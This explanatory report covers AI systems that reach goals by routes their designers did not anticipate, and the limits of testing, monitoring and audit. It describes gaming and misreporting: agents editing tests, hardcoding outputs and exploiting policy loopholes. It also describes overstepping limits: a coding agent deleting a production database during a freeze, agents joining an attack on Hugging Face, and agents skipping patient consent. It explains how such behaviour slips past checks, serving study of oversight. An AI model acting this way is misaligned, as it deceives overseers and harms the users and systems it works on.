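# Auditing and observing AI systems that find strategies their designers did not anticipate

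## How AI systems come to act in ways nobody planned

An AI system that works towards a goal can reach it in a way that its designers did not plan, test for or think to forbid. This may be a welcome discovery, or it may satisfy the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose. In the second case, the people in charge can easily miss the problem because they see the result they were looking for. Companies and governments now give such systems access to real computers, and to find out what the systems do with it, they depend on tests, monitoring, records and audits that were developed for older kinds of software.

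An online shop might use a program to price its orders. The programmer has written in a rule that multiplies the price by the quantity and takes off 10% for three items or more, so three items at $10 each should come to $27. Anyone can check the program by working out the right price for some orders and comparing the results. The program may contain mistakes, but a person chose every step it takes, and there is one output to expect for each input.

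The designers of many AI systems decide what counts as success but do not write the steps for achieving it. Instead, an automatic search looks for actions that succeed. Reinforcement learning is a widely used way to run that search. The system tries something, a scoring procedure turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the system so that actions that led to a high reward become more likely. After many thousands of attempts, the system may be very good at earning reward, but its designers can find out how it does so only by examining it.

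### One task and several ways to pass it

Software repair is a convenient example because developers train AI models on a great deal of it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup. Developers take a public software project, return it to its state before someone fixed a known bug, and give the AI system the bug report. They also have a set of tests, which are short programs that run the software and compare its results with the correct ones. The tests fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. The system earns the reward if the tests pass once it has finished.

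Suppose the bug is that the shop's pricing program no longer applies its discount. The test orders three items at $10 each, expects a total of $27 and gets $30. The job goes to an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or other software. The agent is built around a language model, a neural network that produces text. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a command, it makes a tool call. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next request.

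A run is one full attempt by the agent at the task. Two runs with the same instructions can differ, so Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, repeats each task several times when it evaluates agents. The surrounding software keeps a transcript of each run, including messages, tool calls, outputs and often the model's written reasoning.

In the pricing task, the agent might run the tests and find that the program returns $30 where the test expects $27. It can restore the missing discount, or it can change 27 to 30 in the test file. It can also add a line that returns 27 for an order of exactly three items at $10, which leaves every other large order overpriced, or make the program quit early with the signal that means success. A route is the sequence of actions by which the agent reaches its result. All four routes end with a report that the tests passed, but only restoring the discount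 corrects the prices.

*Coding or Cheating?* lists all the shortcuts in this example among the known ways to earn the reward without doing the work. *Truthgate* (2026) explains that they work because the scoring software runs its tests on the files the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes subtler cases in which agents keep a piece of code because they expect the grader to accept it, without any evidence from debugging that the code is right.

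Putting the tests out of the agent's reach helps, but it closes only one route among many. *Coding or Cheating?* is mainly about another, in which the agent looks up the official repair. Developers usually copy a whole project before winding it back to the earlier version, so the copy may still contain that repair. NIST, the US standards agency, noted in late 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of bug-fixing, had caught agents searching a project's history in this way. NIST attributes much of the difficulty to tools. An agent that can write and run code can act on its surroundings in many different ways, and some of them will be ways of passing that the task's author never considered.

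### What the reward leaves out

The reward R is 1 if the tests pass at the end of a run and 0 if they fail, regardless of how the system reached that result.

In an invented example, an agent makes ten training runs. In eight of them it tries to repair the program, and it succeeds three times. In the other two it edits the test, which works both times. Five of the ten runs earn the reward of 1, so the average is 0.5. A common training method compares each run with the average, strengthening the actions in runs that scored above it and weakening those in runs that scored below. Each success therefore counts for +0.5 and each failure for −0.5. The repair attempts add up to 3 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = −1, and the test edits to 2 × 0.5 = +1. This round of training moves the agent towards editing tests because editing is easier.

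Real training covers many tasks and also makes the agent better at honest repair, so the agent won't necessarily settle on the shortcut. But nothing in the reward discourages it from doing so.

Agents also behave this way outside training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents built from six leading models and told some of them that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. In the first round, with no teammate's work to copy, 33% of those agents cheated. Some agents may take shortcuts because they are stuck, and others when they could have done the job properly. ImpossibleBench isolates the first case with coding tasks that no legitimate solution can pass, so every pass is a shortcut. According to *Truthgate*, leading models often pass, especially on tasks drawn from whole software projects.

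### Two early examples

The behaviour is older than agents built on language models. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Anyone who read only the benchmark figures would have thought it was an excellent racer.

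In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. When the reward was 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, an arm that started with both bricks on the table never learned the task, because random movement almost never produces a stack. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In one version, the arm earned 0.125 for getting its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the stack.

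These partial rewards helped the arm learn but also created loopholes. At one stage the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm collected it by flipping the brick over. In another failure the arm did not stack at all, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use "specification gaming", the title of their paper, to mean behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Recent work on agents more often calls this "reward hacking". They had collected about 60 examples by then, and they attribute the behaviour to a flaw in the specification, since the learning algorithm had done what it was designed to do. A better rule for the Lego task, stacking a red brick on a blue one, would also require the top of the red brick to be above its bottom, and its bottom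 to line up with the top of the blue brick. Such requirements are easy to leave out because nobody would think to state them to a person.

The same ability to search can also produce welcome surprises. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped brick, and say they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

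The boat and the brick are older examples, from small systems that learned one game or one movement from scratch. Models of late 2026 also cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows agents cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

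Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to grow as algorithms improved, because a strong search can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. Later evidence on whether more capable models do this more often is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with fixed limits and used an automated monitor to check the record of each run for breaches of those limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time, but that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter a good deal. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found studies with conflicting results.

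Rogero is more confident that the exploits have become more sophisticated, and the early prediction looks right on this point. The boat's exploit required only a lagoon and some timing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how an automatic scorer worked.

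### What overseers take for granted

People responsible for an AI system can keep track of it in several ways. An acceptance test helps a buyer or operator decide whether the system works well enough to put into use. Monitoring shows what the system is doing while there may still be time to step in. Logging keeps a record that people can later use to work out what happened. In an audit, someone independent of those who run the system checks it, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims or standards.

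All of these work best when people know the ways the system can behave. Established methods require testers to be able to divide up or bound the possible behaviour, so that a sample can stand for the whole. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that these methods never required testers to write down every behaviour in advance.

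The pricing program shows why that condition matters. If it takes a price and a quantity as two 64-bit numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to test. But a tester can split the orders into those below three items and those at three or above, add a few unusual cases such as zero and negative quantities, and try a handful from each group. The same lines of code handle every order in a group, so the results from a handful are good evidence about the rest.

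Suppose that an agent chooses among 20 actions at each of 30 steps. It can then take 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, different routes, and an agent that can type any command has far more than 20 choices at each step. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to sort the routes into groups whose members behave alike, not that there are so many of them. Two runs may match for 29 steps and differ only at the step where the agent opens the test file in one of them.

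Monitoring faces a similar difficulty. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes an agent for financial auditors that handles a simple bank reconciliation in one session and a complicated set of documents in the next. An average over such different sessions can look good even when some of them go badly wrong. A log contains only what someone guessed in advance would be worth recording. If it keeps only test results, an edited test and a repaired program leave identical entries. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) argues that traditional audits rely on after-the-fact checklists and occasional reviews, and so miss the interactions between an agent and its tools. The paper proposes a replacement, so its criticism should be read with some caution, but a checklist can hardly include an item for a strategy nobody has thought of.

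Researchers disagree about how much of the older practice can survive. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional assurance expects software to behave in use as it did under test. Agents break that expectation because of how they are designed, they argue, and better testing will not restore it. Richard and colleagues agree that broad claims about a whole system lack support, but think that narrower claims can still be supported. Their position seems more useful, and the pricing task shows both its appeal and its limits. An operator who makes the test files read-only, and checks that the restriction holds, has good grounds for claiming that the agent did not edit them. That claim does not cover the special case for three items at $10, the early exit, or anything else the agent might have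 tried, all of which fall into the gap between what the agent does and what its overseers can check.

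## What makes a strategy unanticipated

Designers record what they expect of an AI system in a specification of what it should and should not do, a set of tests, and a list of risks. An unanticipated strategy reaches a goal in a way that none of these covers. It need not be clever or harmful.

A specification or a list of risks covers a route if it describes that route, or a group of routes narrow enough that a reader would know what to look for. A test covers a route if taking the route would change the test's result. In the pricing task, a second test that orders four items would cover the trick of returning $27 for exactly three items at $10, because the program would charge $40 instead of $36. A strategy can break a rule and still be unanticipated. For example, an instruction to "fix the bug properly" forbids the trick but doesn't cover it, because nobody could work out from those words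 what to test.

A strategy can also be new to the designers but familiar to a specialist. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. One concerns M-FOS, a method for training agents to influence how their opponents learn in repeated games. The agents arrived at "extortion", a way of playing that secures one player the larger share of the gains. Game theorists had published this strategy about a decade earlier, so a team that included one might well have anticipated it.

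### Errors, drift and misuse

Operators see many surprises that are not strategies. In a malfunction, part of the system fails to do what it was built to do, and the failure serves no goal. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, describes how a typing error in a 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, which left bereaved families with tax bills of $10,000 or more. He calls the error a bug but not a vulnerability, because no taxpayer could use it to pay less.

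Strategies can be hard to tell apart from random errors. Repetition is one clue. *BABA-Bench* (2026) gives agents long tasks to do on behalf of simulated patients. In 256 pairings of a model with a scenario, the agent acted without a permission it needed, and in 68% of those pairings it did so in at least two repeats. But repetition doesn't prove that the behavior is a strategy, because a model might overlook the same rule every time.

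A better check is to change which reading of an instruction serves the model's goal. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) used instructions with two possible readings, such as a tax rule of the form "A and B or C". One reading gives the lower tax rate until the experimenters swap the percentages, and then the other does. A model that misunderstood the rule should keep its reading after the swap, while a model exploiting the ambiguity should switch. Models with competing goals did misread selectively, favouring the operator's goal over the user's request.

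Drift is a decline in performance that occurs when an unchanged system operates in a changed environment. For example, an agent that files invoices may start misfiling them after a supplier changes its invoice layout, even though the agent hasn't found a new strategy.

In misuse, a person supplies the improper aim. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own a group of agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests and handed over 124 email records. This was a serious failure, but the agents did not find a new strategy. Misuse can also involve an unanticipated strategy, as when a user asks a model for a loophole and it finds one that nobody knew about.

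### Two questions about any strategy

To decide what to do about an unanticipated strategy, an overseer can ask whether the written rules allow it and whether it serves the purpose of those rules. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must not edit the test files, so that the tests remain a fair check on the prices.

| | Serves the purpose | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules allow it** | The agent restores the discount in a way the programmer had not thought of | The agent adds a line that returns $27 for exactly three items at $10 |
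| **Rules forbid it** | The agent corrects a typing error in a test that expects $72 instead of $27 | The agent changes the expected total from $27 to $30 to match the faulty program |

The bottom row is awkward for anyone who watches only for rule-breaking, because both entries are edits to a test file.

Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, made a welcome discovery. It sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, where an adventurous person might bet $150. The rules had always allowed such bets, but strong players associated them with bad play. Dharna and colleagues quote its developer Noam Brown, who recalled that the professionals received a log of all the program's hands at the end of each day and still lost. Bets far larger than the pot have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

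A loophole strategy obeys the written rules but defeats their purpose. Anthropic described an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in late 2025. In a customer service test called τ2-bench, the model worked for a simulated airline whose policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. The test's designers expected it to refuse such requests. Instead, it sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In other runs, it used a rule that let any passenger change cabin. It upgraded the customer to ordinary economy, where the policy allowed flight changes, then changed the flight and sometimes moved the customer back to basic economy.

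The system card treats this as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's announcement of the same model, calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" and says the test marked it as a failure because it was unanticipated. Both descriptions are defensible because the policy does not state its purpose. If the airline wants people who need flexibility to pay for it, a customer who buys the upgrade and keeps it serves that purpose, but one who then moves back down does not. If the airline wants basic economy passengers to stay on their flights, every version of the route defeats the purpose.

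Clear examples of breaches that serve a purpose are harder to find than to invent. *BABA-Bench* comes close to providing some. Some of its agents achieved the outcome the patient needed but broke a permission rule, for instance by scheduling care without the patient's consent. Agents read the document on when to obtain consent in 76% of runs, and 29% of those runs still included a breach. The agents that committed these breaches served the purpose of the task but not that of the consent rule, which is to let patients decide. An overseer who checks only whether the task was completed will misclassify such cases.

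The agent that corrects the mistyped test could instead have left it unchanged and reported the error. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) builds tasks around that choice by giving the agent an instruction to finish and a rule it can't follow if it does, so it has to break the rule or stop before finishing.

In the remaining combination, a system breaks the rules and also defeats their purpose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Replit coding agent that ran destructive commands on a live system during an explicit freeze on changes. A company founder who was using the agent reported that it had deleted the production database. It is unclear what goal the deletion served, so it may have been a malfunction. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a clearer example of a strategy because the agents had an apparent goal.

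### The SocioHack experiment

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on loophole strategies so far. It introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory environments, to test whether a model trained only to score well under a set of rules will find the loopholes in them.

Thirty-two of the environments are historical. For each, the researchers took a real regulation with a documented loophole, such as the US rules on share sales by company insiders. They removed the amendments that later closed the loophole and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are synthetic. A language model wrote them around a chosen type of loophole, and people checked and refined them. The last 20 are fictional. They keep the structure of the synthetic environments but use invented settings, such as a magical academy, so that the model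 being tested can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the regulation, its role and task, the scoring rules, and a list of patches, which are added rules that close loopholes. It does not receive the answer key, the list of actions that the simulator recognises, or the hidden rules that determine their effects, and it is not told to look for loopholes.

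In each round the model writes six plans in ordinary prose. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translates each plan into actions, works out their consequences and calculates a score. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, Gemini-3-flash also writes a patch for the loophole, which goes on the list for the next round. Each environment has ten rounds, for a total of 60 plans.

A plan gets no reward if it violates a patch or is malformed. Otherwise it gets 0.5, or 1 if its score beats the best so far, plus a number between 0 and 1 for its rank among the valid plans in the round. Suppose the best score so far is 400, two of the six plans violate patches, and the other four score 100, 200, 300 and 500. If the ranks are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the valid plans get rewards of about 0.5, 0.83, 1.17 and 2. The average over all six is 0.75, so training strengthens the plan that scored 500 by 1.25 and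 weakens the two violations by 0.75 each. The winning loophole is then patched, so repeating it earns nothing and the model has to find another way to get a reward.

Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of the real amendments that matched at least one of the model's strategies, and precision, the share of the model's strategies that matched a real amendment. They compared training with three search methods that used the same number of plans but left the model unchanged.

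| Method, historical environments | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Writing all 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolutionary search (combining and altering good plans) | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing patch list | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Training did best, but the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes just by writing 60 plans. On the other subsets, training had no lead in recall. It reached 51.95% on the synthetic environments, against 52.39% for evolutionary search. On the fictional ones it reached 52.10%, against 60.60% for writing all the plans at once. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the planted loopholes, which any method finds early, leaving little else to discover.

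Memory could also explain the historical results, because the model may have read about these loopholes and their closure. It can't be the whole explanation, since the untrained model did better in the invented worlds than on real regulations. Wording also affected whether the model complied. It often refused when the researchers asked it outright to hack the system, but almost never when they asked for a plan that would score well.

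After near-duplicates were removed, the share of strategies that matched no known patch was 12.8% on the historical subset, 34.2% on the synthetic and 32.6% on the fictional. A strategy may match no patch because it is new or because it is no good, so these figures cannot be read as rates of discovery. The same mismatches count as errors in the precision figure. On a scale from 1 to 4, the trained model's strategies averaged 2.80 for feasibility on the historical subset and 1.86 on the fictional one. Liu and colleagues caution that novel strategies need to be checked for feasibility.

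The larger limit is that one model, Gemini-3-flash, simulates the environments, scores the outcomes, writes the patches and judges the matches. Humans checked parts of this work. They agreed with the model on whether a strategy matched an amendment in 93 of 100 cases, and accepted 89.8% of its translations of plans into actions. When the researchers asked the model that wrote the plans which of two plans would score higher, it was right only 53.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that it was not exploiting the simulator's biases.

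That last test is weaker than it looks, because a system can be trained to exploit a simulator's quirks without being able to predict them when asked. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, which would not have worked in the real game. SocioHack is good evidence that models under pressure to score will write loophole strategies, but much weaker evidence about how many of those strategies would work on a real regulator.

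### Can a list of forbidden strategies be complete?

Designers could anticipate more strategies by listing more of them in their documents, but many writers on the subject think that no list can cover them all. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that a task description in ordinary language tells an agent what to do without listing every action it may or may not take. Schneier goes further and argues that every system of rules will always contain exploitable ambiguities. He appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent, and believes that something similar holds generally. This is at best an analogy, because Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems that can express arithmetic and does not show that other kinds of rules, such as an airline's booking policy, must have loopholes.

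The better argument is practical. An agent with a command line can take more routes than anyone can list. Listing the permitted steps instead of the forbidden ones doesn't solve this. Claude Opus 4.5 used only permitted steps when it changed the cabin and then the flight, and a strict list of approved strategies would have ruled out Libratus's overbets.

Designers who patch one unanticipated strategy can still meet others. In a game of hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues recount, the hiders first learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls. Liu and colleagues extended five of their historical environments to 100 rounds and found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. Many later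 plans used the same mechanism as an earlier one, reworded to comply with the patch. The patches did have some effect. Scores mostly peaked early, and in four of the five environments no plan passed in the final round.

The best objection is that somebody already knew about most of the historical loopholes. Liu and colleagues call them "well-known historical artefacts". One of the model's plans for cheap air travel matched nine of ten known amendments, and it reads like tips from frequent flyers, such as booking a longer trip and getting off at the connection. Even strategies that go beyond the enacted rules may not be new. In the drug patent environment, some of the model's later strategies corresponded to reforms that members of Congress had proposed but not passed. A designer who had asked a specialist would have anticipated much of this.

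Designers can also use better lists to decide where to look first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone bracket. They listed 14 of these flaws and, for each, multiplied how often the model produced the nonsense before training by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, nonsense that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards a step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6), while nonsense that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time earns about one. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product. Ranking the flaws by the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first one exploited in only six of those runs.

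This result is impressive, but the researchers had deliberately taught the model all 14 patterns, and the method ranks only flaws already on the list. In each of four further runs, they blocked one pattern and the model exploited another.

Some strategies are new even to specialists. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme assembled 36 known US tax schemes, 29 of them from the tax authority's public register of identified schemes. When given the background, goals and legal texts behind known schemes, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working scheme that appears to be entirely new. We can't tell from one such case, among generally mediocre results, how common they are, and the model is now old. But one case is enough to refute the claim that models only rediscover what specialists know.

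A list of forbidden methods is worth having and improving, but nobody can show that it is complete. A rule about outcomes can cover methods that nobody has described. When Anthropic changed the airline policy to state that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Such a rule works as a safeguard only if the airline can tell when a booking has in effect been modified. That is fairly easy to check for a flight, but the outcomes of most of what agents do are much harder to check.

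## The gap between what a system does and what can be checked

The verification gap is the difference between what a system does and what its overseers can check. For example, an airline can look up which flight a passenger is on, but it can't as easily find out everything an agent did in its booking system. Overseers may want to check the result, how the system reached it, or whether the system did anything they would object to. In the pricing task, each of these requires different evidence.

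| What to check | Question for the shop | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Do orders now get the right totals? | A sample of orders, with the right totals worked out separately |
| Route | Did the agent repair the program in an acceptable way? | A record of the commands it ran and the files it changed |
| Absence | Did the agent leave everything else alone? | An account of everything it could have reached |

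The shop can have excellent evidence on one row and none on another.

### A machine-checked proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code but no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

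The code is written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, performs this check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by one of its fixed rules, so it doesn't matter who or what thought of the step.

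The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. Experts had confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
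4. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first of these depends on human judgement, and a mistake there would make the others worthless. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of 3 or more, and a straightforward way to state it in Lean is that no natural numbers satisfy the equation. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem would pass.

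Lean code can also state the wrong theorem without anyone having made a mistake. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean could easily have assumed so. The Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published its formal statement, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, before there was a proof to fit it to.

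Checkers didn't need to know how Claude found the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but they did need to rule out hidden assumptions, since anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom. Lean lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so they could rule these out completely. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran that check on all 175,187 files and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

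Even with formal proofs, it is hard to establish that code does nothing harmful. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran them in an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. A correct theorem is no evidence that the code around it is harmless. The people checking the Riemann proof avoided this problem by exporting the proof to a file that runs no code and giving that file to the proof checkers.

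### A detector design and a finished task

Spektrum, a German science magazine, reported that an AI model had found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors and that nobody understood why it worked. These detectors use laser light to measure tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. Physicists can test such a design without knowing why it works. A simulator can use the known laws of optics to calculate how strongly the detector would respond to a passing wave and how much noise would hide the signal. If the results are good, physicists can build the detector and measure its performance.

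Checking a detector design is much more expensive than checking a proof, and the result is less certain. A simulator can leave out something that matters, as the neural imitation of Doom did, and testing the design at full size means building a detector with arms kilometres long. Even a working detector could fail under conditions that nobody has tried. But the physicists can ignore how the model found the design, as the mathematicians did, because its value depends on its performance, however many bad designs the model tried first.

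An agent with access to real computers is different because the steps it takes have effects of their own. Suppose the shop's agent restores the discount correctly, but first copies a file of real customer orders to a public website to try out the repair there. The price test passes, but the customers' details are now public, and no test of prices could reveal that.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes by violating the rules. Most benchmarks score only outcomes, so an agent that bypasses an authorisation step or invents a confirmation gets the same score as one that follows the procedure. The paper proposes scoring the procedure as well, including whether the agent complied with policy and whether its statements matched the data it had seen. However, the paper also reports task definitions that left out legitimate routes, and a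 checker with an incomplete list of acceptable steps will fail good work. Scoring the procedure also requires a reliable record of what the agent did, because an agent's stated intent can differ from what its commands do to the computer.

The Hugging Face attack shows how little an overseer may learn from results alone. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already found and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that agents in its own tests were responsible.

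### Is checking easier than producing?

There is a hopeful argument that oversight can keep up with AI systems however capable they become. Pesce (2026), in *Limits of Truth*, defends a version of it, with an important reservation. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Producing a good answer costs much more than checking one.
2. The check does not become less reliable as the system producing the answers becomes more capable.
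3. An answer that passes the check is what people wanted.
4. People can therefore rely on systems far more capable than themselves, as long as they reject whatever fails.

Many problems are harder to solve than to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. The Riemann proof took Alpöge months of work with Claude. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker, nanoda, verified the whole exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

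That speed is possible only after someone has put the proof into a form that a machine can check. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI has made this work much faster, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. But someone still has to do it, and most of what agents produce does not come in a form that a machine can check.

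Some claims also take a lot of work to check by nature. An opponent can't confirm a chess program's claim that a move wins just by looking at the move, because the claim depends on every possible reply, the answers to those replies, and so on. Claims that something never happens have the same form. A single transcript can show that an agent leaks data, but to show that it never does, an overseer has to examine every case or find an argument that covers them all.

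The claim that a check stays reliable against a more capable system also needs qualifying. Pesce argues that nothing can outsmart a proof checker because it has no mind to persuade, but a checker is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel, and that people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he took the risk seriously enough to write con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Pesce's claim is close to true of a checker like that, but it is false of human reviewers, who tire, can be persuaded, and may not understand the work.

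The weakest step is assuming that passing the check means people got what they wanted. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to set prices that will keep customers loyal for years. Checking this directly takes years, and by then many other things will have affected sales, so the owner might count this month's repeat orders instead. Counting them is easy, however capable the agent is. But the agent can pass this check by offering a steep discount that ends on the first of next month, even if customers don't stay loyal afterward.

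The owner could ask an expert to judge the plan, but this works only while the expert can follow it. Pesce calls the limit of what a person can judge their "discernment horizon". His reservation about the hopeful argument is that, beyond this limit, people can still verify that an answer meets a specification but can't tell whether the specification was worth meeting. They can use other AI models as interpreters, but then they have to check the interpreters or trust them.

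AI may also improve fastest where results are easy to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, is quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) predicting that the methods behind the proof will "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, people will give many goals that have no good test to agents that are very good at passing tests. The hopeful argument holds for proofs and other work that people can specify exactly, but for long-term or loosely defined goals it depends on a check that nobody has.

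### What computability rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a program that could examine any AI system and report whether it is safe. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

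The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a perfect safety checker could always tell whether a program will ever output a negative price. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that runs M on w without printing anything, then outputs −1. The new program outputs a negative price if M eventually stops, and outputs nothing if M runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether M stops on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input, so the perfect checker can't exist.

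In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to make a broader argument about systems that can run any computation and rewrite themselves. He tries to rule out each way of getting around the theorem.

Real computers are finite, so an overseer could in principle check one fixed, finite system by going through all its states. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this, but says that the search may take too long to be practical, and that no algorithm can settle the question for all finite systems. If a system rewrites itself, the overseer also needs to know whether the next version will still be safe, and he shows that Rice's theorem also applies to this question. A second AI system could act as supervisor, but he argues that one strong enough for the job would be just as hard to verify, as would any system supervising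 it.

He then argues that passing a finite set of tests cannot establish the absence of misbehavior, because some program passes every test and misbehaves on every other input. If the shop tests orders of up to 100 items, a program can price those correctly and get every order of 101 or more wrong. Adding a test for 101 only moves the boundary, because another program goes wrong from 102.

The mathematics here is much stronger than his conclusion that only narrow systems can be certified as permanently safe. Rice's theorem concerns a method that must work for every program, including programs written to defeat it. People can still prove properties of a particular program, and a programmer can write the program to make the proof easy.

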